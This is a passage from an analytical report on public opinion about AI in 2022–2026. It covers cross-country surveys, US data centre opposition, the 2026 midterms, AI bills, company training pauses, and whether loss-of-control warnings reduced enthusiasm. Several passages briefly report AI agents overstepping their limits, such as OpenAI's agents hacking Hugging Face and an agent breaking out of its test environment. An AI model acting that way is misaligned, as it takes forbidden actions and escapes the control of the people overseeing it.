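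Pew surveyed 25 countries, 14 of which the International Monetary Fund classifies as advanced economies. On average, 37% of people in those 14 countries were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 32% in the other 11. Among people who gave an answer, the averages were 38% and 36%. The United States and South Korea, at opposite ends of the ranking by concern, are both advanced economies.

The gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies is probably smaller than it looks. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people online, which in countries such as India reaches an unusually connected part of the population. Pew interviewed Indians face to face and found that fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. According to Poushter and colleagues, people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI. Gillespie and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting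 for age and education, but that adjustment does not correct for leaving out people who are offline.

Economic growth is another explanation, with much less evidence to support it. Ipsos links confidence in India and the Philippines to their fast-growing economies, but a comparison of five countries cannot separate the effect of growth from the effects of other differences between them.

### Trust in institutions

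Trust in the institutions that govern and develop AI is the explanation with the most data. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and both populations were among the least concerned about AI. Among Greeks, only 22% had that trust and 47% were mainly concerned. Americans were in between on trust, at 44%, but were the most concerned. Poushter and colleagues also found that people with a more favorable opinion of the European Union, the United States or China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI, so wider political attitudes evidently affect trust in AI regulation.

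Gillespie and colleagues compared four possible influences on people's trust in AI systems, using a statistical model that estimates how strongly each is associated with trust when the others are held constant:

| Influence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Belief that safeguards are adequate, and confidence in the institutions using AI | +0.62 |
| Expected benefits | +0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | +0.11 |
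| Concern about risks | −0.08 |

Taken at face value, this means that a warning that only raises concern about risks would hardly reduce trust in AI. But someone who believes that existing laws make AI safe has nearly said that they trust it, so part of the 0.62 comes from asking almost the same question twice. Trust in AI could also make people more confident in the institutions behind it, rather than the other way around.

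In the American survey analysed by Bullock and colleagues, perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI. The small coefficient for risk does not necessarily contradict this, because it comes from a study of trust in AI systems, and worry about risks may affect trust far less than it affects support for a slowdown.

People outside the United States and China also depend on foreign governments to restrain many of the leading AI companies. Across the countries in Pew's survey, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, but 37% trusted the United States and 27% China. This may help explain why 76% of people in the 47-country study wanted international laws on AI.

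### Use of AI

People tend to be more positive about AI in countries where they use it more. In the 47-country study, 80% of people in emerging economies used it regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. The pollster Mandate found a similar pattern in a survey of almost 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries, according to the online magazine Social Europe. In Britain, 37% used chatbots weekly, compared with 47% in the United States and 65% in Spain. In Britain, 46% thought AI was already harming society, as did 50% in the United States, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

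Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Use and worry both rose between 2022 and 2024, which is evidence against the idea that use generally reassures people. Employees' use rose most in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, while worry rose most in Brazil, Israel, Estonia, the Netherlands and Finland.

Lower concern in continental Europe may also mean that people have not made up their minds. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know whether AI was good or bad. Social Europe suggests that Europeans have seen fewer job losses attributed to AI and less conflict over data centres. Far fewer Europeans than Americans said that a data centre next door would be bad news, but this does not show that data centres caused the wider difference in opinion.

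### Exposure to the English-language debate

Many of the best-known warnings were written in English about American companies, and concern looks higher in rich English-speaking countries. In Pew's survey, an average of 46% of people in the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain were mainly concerned, compared with 33% in the ten other advanced economies. Mandate also found that majorities of progressive voters in the United States and Britain considered AI harmful, but found no such majority among comparable voters in Hungary, Poland or Spain.

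Italians, Brazilians and Greeks were about as concerned as Australians. The five largest increases in worry between 2022 and 2024 were all outside the main English-speaking countries, though many Dutch people, Finns and Israelis can follow a debate in English.

How much people have heard about AI does not seem to explain why some countries are more worried about it than others. At least half of adults in France, Germany and Japan had heard a lot about AI, slightly more than in the United States, but far fewer were mainly concerned about it than in the United States. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between the share who had heard a lot and the share who were mainly concerned is about 0.36. With so few countries, a correlation that large would occur by chance more than one time in 20. It falls to about 0.23 when people who gave no answer are excluded.

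Within countries, the relationship between awareness and concern is often reversed. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In Greece, where the generation gap is particularly wide, 68% of people under 35 had heard a lot about AI and 18% were mainly concerned. Among those aged 50 and over, 20% had heard a lot and 59% were mainly concerned.

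Young Greeks may have heard about AI mainly as a useful tool, while older Greeks may have heard about it from alarming television reports. To test the English-language explanation properly, researchers would need to ask people in several countries whether they had heard that AI might escape human control, and measure how often their local news carried that warning.

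## Use of AI, local opposition and votes

Both use of AI and worry about it rose in 17 countries between 2022 and 2024, and Americans' use has kept growing since then even as their views have become more negative. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from roughly a third in 2024. The share of workers using AI in their jobs rose from 16% to 21%. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users worldwide at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

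Quinnipiac University asked Americans about particular tasks in two polls:

| Has used AI tools for | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researching topics of interest | 37% | 51% |
| Analysing data | 17% | 27% |
| School or work projects | 24% | 27% |
| Creating images | 16% | 24% |
| Nothing (has never used AI tools) | 33% | 27% |

Americans grew more pessimistic about AI over the same eleven months.

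### Using AI while wanting limits on it

Many people who use AI also want the government to regulate it more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey conducted in February and March 2026, in which 67% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. At least 32% must therefore have been in both groups.

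People can reasonably use chatbots and still vote for rules that slow all AI companies down, much as a driver can support stricter limits on exhaust fumes. If one person stopped using a chatbot, the companies would develop new models just as fast, and that person would lose help with their work. Some users may also think that today's chatbots are safe and that the danger lies in much more capable systems, as most of the extinction warnings claim. Some people also use AI because their employer expects them to.

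Growing use of AI is therefore weak evidence that people are happy with the pace of development. Avoiding AI is also weak evidence of protest, since 60% of the people in Pew's survey who did not use chatbots said this was because they were not interested.

People who feel they know AI well seem more likely to be very concerned about it and also more likely to be excited about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. In the first group, 44% were at least somewhat excited, compared with 12% in the second.

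### Opposition to data centres

AI systems run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. Local voters and councils can sometimes block a data centre, so people can obstruct the AI industry while still using chatbots themselves.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Annenberg found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Among people who took a side, opposition was similar, at 73% in Quinnipiac's poll and 70% in Annenberg's.

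In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), the share of Americans against data centres within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to half in October. Opposition had also become more partisan by July, as Long and Blaeser (2026) reported in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*. Even so, most voters in both parties opposed a data centre in their community by November. *Data Center Doldrums*, by the pollster Lundry (2026), cites a CBS News exit poll that put opposition at 87% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans.

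Electricity costs are the most common reason for opposition. When Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons, 72% said electricity costs were part of their reason, 64% said water use was and 41% said noise was. The poll did not ask about loss of control of AI, so it cannot show how many opponents had that in mind.

In late October 2026, the polling firm TrueDot offered a wider choice in a survey that OpenAI paid for. The firm asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them about data centres, and 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% "AI harms", 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. "AI harms" could mean lost jobs or deepfakes as easily as a system that escapes control. If each voter could give only one answer, as seems likely from the figures, loss of control was the main worry for at most 15% and probably far fewer.

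Some politicians link data centres to the risks of AI. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, called for a pause in both AI development and data centre construction. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that even a 5% chance of a bioweapon, an AI-backed dictatorship or "a rogue AI hacker taking down the economy" was too great a risk. This argument may have appealed to voters who already disliked a local data centre project, but it was probably not what first turned them against it.

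Voters also oppose data centres more when they are closer to home. In a Stockton University poll reported by Lundry, New Jersey voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Voters who mainly feared what AI might do to humanity would have little reason to object more to a nearby data centre than to a distant one.

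On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 47 local measures on data centres, by Lundry's count, and supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) gives a total of 41 measures, of which the same side won all but one. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents had collected signatures to overturn four decisions allowing data centres on farmland and other rural land. About 80% of voters chose to overturn them, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

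These places were not typical, because towns are more likely to hold a vote where opponents have already organised, but the results differed by type of measure. Support for restrictions averaged 79% when the measure concerned a specific project, but 51% when it only set a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments, and did not mention data centres. Voters evidently opposed specific projects more than they supported caution in general.

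### What managers do after hearing about job losses

An experiment with managers provides rare direct evidence that a worry about AI can slow its adoption. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) examines whether middle managers hold back technology that their superiors want. In November 2025 the researchers recruited about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in Britain, and randomly assigned each to one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another summarised evidence that it makes them more productive, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

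Afterwards the managers rated how likely they were to adopt new AI tools and to expand, slow or halt existing use. They also said whether they would argue for more or less AI in their organisation. The video about job losses lowered both intended adoption and willingness to argue for AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, perhaps because more than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI. But it made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for AI.

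After the job-loss video showed them that AI can replace workers, managers planned to buy less AI. They also reduced their staffing plans, by 0.2 standard deviations. Managers who had expected to expand their teams cut their AI plans the most. Merritt and colleagues think these managers wanted to preserve the status quo. In the researchers' analysis, lower expected benefits and higher perceived risks explained the fall in support for AI about equally.

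The experiment measured managers' intentions minutes after they watched a video, and a manager under pressure from an enthusiastic chief executive may act differently a month later. The participants also came from Prolific, whose members tend to be comfortable with technology. Most importantly for this report, the worry studied was about jobs rather than alignment. Nobody seems to have tested how managers respond to a film about an AI agent breaking out of its test environment. It might affect them even more, since an unreliable agent could damage their own firm, or they might see it as a problem for OpenAI to solve.

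### AI in the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 after a campaign in which AI was unusually prominent. The news site Semafor, which Merchant quotes, reported an analysis showing that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions one such advertisement, in Montana, in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. But most of the attention went to data centres and their costs. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

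The number of votes this changed is disputed, partly because the surveys asked about it in very different ways. The first three results below are from Lundry, and the other two are from Hashim and colleagues.

| Survey | What voters said about AI or data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
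| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI was the most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena | AI or data centres were the most important issue, in an open question | Under 0.5% |

An experiment within the TrueDot survey helps to explain the range. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, were asked how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% chose "a lot" or "some". The other half were first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. In that half, 33% reported any influence. Many voters will evidently say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes that it did. In the NBC poll, 90% also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

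Lundry concludes that the election was about the cost of living and that data centres were the part of it voters could see and vote against. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped them win. These views are compatible if data centres helped Democrats by giving voters something to blame for their electricity bills. None of these analysts attributes the result to fear of losing control of AI.

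The record of AI campaign groups is also hard to interpret. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, at $72.3 million. Groups allied with the industry spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour AI safety rules or oppose the power of technology companies spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. But Democrats did very well overall that year, so some of these candidates might have lost anyway.

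### Why AI has not split the parties

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are, but AI divides the parties less than most issues do. In early 2026, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than President Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with about 75 points on immigration and the economy.

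*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read a fictitious politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, except for a control group, which read no statement. The optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition on Change.org.

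| Statement | Change in demand for intervention | Change in willingness to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share but did not make people more willing to act, and the other two statements made them less willing. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. Pessimists became less worried about jobs after reading an optimistic statement, and optimists became more worried after a pessimistic one. Battiston and colleagues argue that parties look for issues that energise their own supporters and divide them from the other side, and that AI did neither.

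In the experiment, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. The survey company allowed the link to appear only at the end, which must have reduced the number of signatures.

When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on demand for intervention. This is one of the few tests of whether the effect of a message about AI lasts. A small effect could have survived, because if the four groups were about equal in size, the survey could not have distinguished a difference of less than 5 points from chance. The American presidential election and the collapse of the German government also took place between the two surveys.

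The statements were about jobs and did not mention loss of control, and the experiment took place two years before the midterms. By 2026 Democratic candidates were campaigning on AI, though mostly on its effect on electricity bills.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had shown interest in AI before the election but passed little. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy was proposing an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders a ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

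Voters seemed to support the strictest of these ideas. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned to ban superintelligence permanently and halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reports that the polling firm Data for Progress asked just over 1,300 likely voters about this plan, and 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans. The firm published the result the day after Coxon's resignation, so it must have done most or all of its interviews before his warning spread.

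*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader bills on the most advanced AI that were pending by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
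| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the concerns of people who warn about losing control of AI. It would let a government body require "meaningful human oversight", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Of the three bills, only this one has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

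Lawmakers are drafting rules about a danger that hardly any voters named as their main reason for opposing AI infrastructure. The warnings may have influenced politicians more directly than they influenced the public. Hashim expects a strong law in early 2027, but Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that Trump can still veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, and the Democrats do not have enough seats for that.

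### Whether deployment has slowed

Public unease had not visibly slowed the spread of AI by the end of 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, more than 14 times the figure for the first half of 2025, according to a pre-election analysis by Hashim and colleagues. Revell reports that after the midterms, analysts still expected heavy capital spending on AI in 2027.

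Local opposition could have more effect. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. A ban in one place may only move a project to another. But if construction does slow, people worried about their bills will have done more to delay advanced AI than any open letter has.

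The clearest delays so far have come from the companies. OpenAI had already said that it had paused training of its most advanced models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, Amodei wrote.

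*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives two main reasons for the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Public opinion is not among the stated reasons. It may have mattered indirectly, since Anthropic had called for a slowdown in September and a new Congress was about to consider regulating it, but nothing in the announcement shows that it did.

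Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the new limits to cost the company much.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

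## Whether awareness of the risk explains the loss of enthusiasm

By the end of 2026 some companies and lawmakers were acting on warnings about losing control of AI, but that doesn't show that the warnings had made the public less enthusiastic about it. If they were the main cause, enough people to shift public opinion must have known about the risk when opinion changed, and opinion should have become more negative again when the warnings multiplied. The American data fit neither condition well. The case that the warnings influenced what people want done about AI is stronger.

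### Too few people seem to have known in 2023

After ChatGPT's release, concern about AI rose 14 percentage points in less than eight months, between 12–18 December 2022 and 31 July–6 August 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024. Unless this awareness peaked in mid-2023 and then fell, it grew by at most 8 points during the rise in concern.

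Suppose every newly aware person switched to being mainly concerned. That would still leave 6 points of the rise unexplained. In reality, some of these people were mainly concerned already, and others will have heard the warning without changing their answer:

rise in concern due to warnings = rise in awareness × share not already concerned × share of those who switch

In December 2022, 62% of Americans were not mainly concerned. If all the newly aware people among them became mainly concerned, the concerned share would rise by 8 × 0.62, or about 5 points. If a quarter of them did, it would rise by just over 1 point.

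This limit is rough because the Observatory's samples are small. The 6-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just beyond what chance would usually produce. The warnings may also have worried some of the 7% who had named AI from the start. But even if everyone who named AI by April 2024 and wasn't already concerned had become concerned, the rise would have been about 9 points (15 × 0.62).

The argument is weakest where it relies on the open-ended question, which misses people who have heard of the risk but list three other causes. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) notes that whether it is better to ask people to recall risks freely or to rate a list depends on the research question.

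The table shows how the limit loosens if only some of the people who know of the risk name AI. The last two columns assume that all and half, respectively, of the newly aware people who were not already mainly concerned became so.

| Share of aware people who name AI | True rise in awareness | Rise in concern if all switch | Rise in concern if half switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 points | 5 points | 2 points |
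| 50% | 16 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 35% | 23 points | 14 points | 7 points |
| 25% | 32 points | 20 points | 10 points |

Warnings could account for the full 14 points if about a third of the people who knew of the risk named AI and the warnings persuaded everyone they could. If the warnings persuaded only half of the people they could, they would account for all 14 points only if little more than a sixth of the people who knew of the risk named AI. About 85% of Americans would then have known of the risk by April 2024.

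A rough check suggests the true share is closer to half. In September 2026, 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development, while 34% of the Observatory's participants had named AI that summer. If the share is half, the warnings explain at most 10 of the 14 points, and that many only if they persuaded everyone.

The following years are harder to reconcile with a large effect. Measured awareness rose by another 9 points between April 2024 and December 2025. If an 8-point rise had produced 14 points of concern in 2023, this one should have produced about 16 more, but concern was 51% in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026. The open question may miss many aware people, but that would explain the difference only if the share of aware people who name AI had changed a lot between the two periods.

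Later warnings may still have had an effect, even though the figures stayed flat. The most easily worried people may have become concerned first, leaving a more sceptical group, or good experiences with chatbots may have offset the warnings.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Between spring and autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Coxon resigned, and Amodei called for limits on AI progress. If news about losing control of AI drives general opinion of it, Americans should have become more negative about AI over those months.

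The best comparison is Quinnipiac University's question about daily life, on which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in March and 53% in September. Quinnipiac called this "little changed". The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, including the design effect. If the September poll was about as precise, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. Pessimism may have grown slightly, but a large increase is very unlikely.

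Other news may have made people more positive over the same six months and hidden an effect of the warnings.

Answers about the speed of development also show no sign of a rise. In YouGov's poll around the start of June, 65% said AI was advancing too fast, compared with 64% in the late September AP-NORC poll (margin of error 2.9 points, according to Labow). Hardly anyone was undecided in the AP-NORC poll, but 12% were in YouGov's, and its figure would have been between 65% and 77% if they had been made to choose.

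The parties were further apart in the second poll, so the total may have stayed stable because their shifts offset each other. Republicans may have followed Trump in opposing a slowdown while Democrats responded to the warnings.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed the same people in February–March and June–July 2026. Between the two rounds, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years fell by 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12.5 points. The survey could evidently detect a change of opinion, but it found one about data centres rather than about AI as a whole. However, the second round ended seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so it missed the most prominent warnings.

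Some measures of awareness and concern did rise. The Observatory recorded a 10-point increase in awareness between December 2025 and the summer, and YouGov reported after a poll on 18–21 September that concerns about AI were "rising quickly". The summer's events may have made people think AI is more dangerous without making them expect more harm in their own lives.

### Fear for jobs

On three pollsters' measures, a growing majority of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

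| Pollster | Earlier share expecting fewer jobs | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| Gallup, next 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University, no time limit | 56% (April 2025) | 70% |

Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 6% of respondents to Gallup's survey expected AI to increase the number of jobs.

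Fear of job losses does not easily explain the timing of the loss of enthusiasm either. In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents expecting fewer jobs rose by 7 points between 2024 and 2026, while the share mainly concerned about AI rose by 1 point. Monmouth also found fear for jobs just as high in 2015 as in 2023.

Jobs do better as an explanation of the second cooling, from about 2025. In Gallup's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 6 points between 2025 and 2026, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 8. Quinnipiac found increases of 14 and 11 points on its own versions of these questions between April 2025 and March 2026. The age groups in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) show a similar link:

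| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | 0 points |

The age groups rank in the same order on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Young adults may also have been more receptive to warnings about extinction. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, people aged 18 to 24 ranked these warnings higher than most other groups did. The Observatory has not published awareness figures by age, so nobody can make the same table for loss of control.

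Other comparisons weaken the case that worry about jobs explains the loss of enthusiasm. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 81% of adults born in 1997 or later expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of those born between 1946 and 1964. Yet the older group was, if anything, slightly more concerned about AI (82% to 78%). Blue-collar and white-collar workers had nearly the same expectations about jobs, but 59% of blue-collar workers expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 50% of white-collar workers.

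As in YouGov's spring survey, people worried less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the poll behind The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. But the article described growing majorities as fearing that AI would take away "their jobs".

### The reasons people give

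In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew also asked people to explain their views in their own words, and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* sorted their main reasons into themes. The figure for job loss comes from New Space Economy's (2025) summary of the survey.

| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share of those who did so |
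|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| It makes information less accurate | 18% |
| People may be unable to control it | 17% |
| Criminals and others will misuse it | 11% |
| It will take jobs | 9% |

Respondents named loss of control almost twice as often as jobs. Dismissing loss of control because of the high polling numbers on jobs therefore requires explaining why so few respondents named jobs here. Perhaps they expect job losses but consider them less serious than other harms, or see them as an economic matter rather than a risk of the technology.

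Even so, the 17% amounts to only about 10% of all adults, and not all of them had misaligned AI in mind. Pew's example of this theme is a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI. People could have that worry about governments even if AI always followed instructions.

NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022) reports that in Pew's November 2021 survey, the three leading reasons given by people who were more concerned than excited about AI were lost jobs, surveillance and privacy, and a lack of human connection. Loss of control was not among them, but it ranked near the top in 2025, which could be an effect of the warnings. However, the 2021 question asked why people were concerned about AI in daily life, while the later one asked why they considered it a high risk to society, which may bring larger dangers to mind.

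When pollsters provide a list, other harms get more agreement. In Annenberg's summer survey, which did not list loss of control, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, 61% children's safety online, 58% jobs and 51% the accuracy of news and information. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covered a similar danger. It reported that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That last figure was only slightly higher, at 43%, among people who had worked in the technology industry.

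These lists show what people dislike now but not what changed their minds. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) tracks opinion over a longer period. Respondents chose between a statement that AI has tremendous potential to improve their lives and one that it threatens their quality of life through "potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data". The share who saw AI as a threat rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. Pessimism can therefore grow on a question that names only familiar harms, though a respondent who mainly feared extinction would probably have chosen the same statement.

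Electricity prices and environmental damage are unlikely causes of the jump in 2023. In POLITICO's poll, only 28% opposed nearby data centres as late as January 2026. These worries have grown since. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reported that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact in 2025, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern grew over the following year. But the Annenberg panel turned sharply against data centres without becoming more negative about AI, so opinions of the two can change independently.

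Distrust of the people leading AI development tracked the second decline in enthusiasm more closely. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who said these people did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. But warnings about AI risk can cause distrust, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

No published analysis seems to have estimated how much fear of losing control contributes to the fall in enthusiasm after controlling for concerns about jobs, privacy and other harms. Bullock and colleagues came closest, but their measure of perceived risk combined extinction with other harms. Measuring each fear separately would be better, but the results would still be hard to interpret because a warning about extinction may also make people warier of everything else AI does.

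Many Americans may not have been picturing the kind of AI that the warnings describe. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42% of the 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 agreed that generative AI systems, such as chatbots, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. People who believe this of current chatbots can still fear future systems, but the belief makes it harder to imagine a machine that resists its makers. The survey was conducted before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

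### The case for an effect on policy views

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast rose by roughly 14 points, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI in daily life did not change. Warnings about future systems could explain this difference. Reading about Coxon gives a woman who likes having a chatbot at work a reason to want his former employers to slow down, without giving her a reason to change her view of the chatbot.

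The experiments fit this account. Johanna's articles increased support for a regulator and a pause, while Bingaman and colleagues' much shorter warning hardly changed general support for AI.

Support for rules is broad. In September 2026, 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac that it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% called it very important. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. Labow found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, even though they were 22 points apart on whether development was too fast.

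It is much less clear that the warnings produced this support. People may want guardrails to protect them from scams and deepfakes as well as from rogue agents. Before the incidents of 2026, and when far fewer people named AI as an extinction risk, 69% already thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The Existential Risk Observatory says that in its past studies, people who were aware of the risk often supported far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause, but so did some who were unaware. People may also call development too fast simply because its speed has surprised them.

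How a warning reaches people could matter more than how many hear it. Conservatives in Engagious' focus groups were unmoved by company heads' forecasts but took the danger more seriously after hearing about a real hack. If incidents persuade people whom forecasts do not, the years before 2026 are a poor guide to the future. Polls were stable in September 2026, which is some evidence against a quick effect, but many people may not yet have heard about the incidents in any detail.

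In Jones's daily survey, support for AI development began to fall around 18 April 2025, the same month "AI 2027" was published, which is some further evidence that warnings about AI risk reduced enthusiasm. But the decline could plausibly have begun at any time from mid-March to late May, long enough to include a lot of other news. Support then fell steadily for a year, which looks more like the result of a continuing cause than of one publication.

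### Evidence that would settle the question

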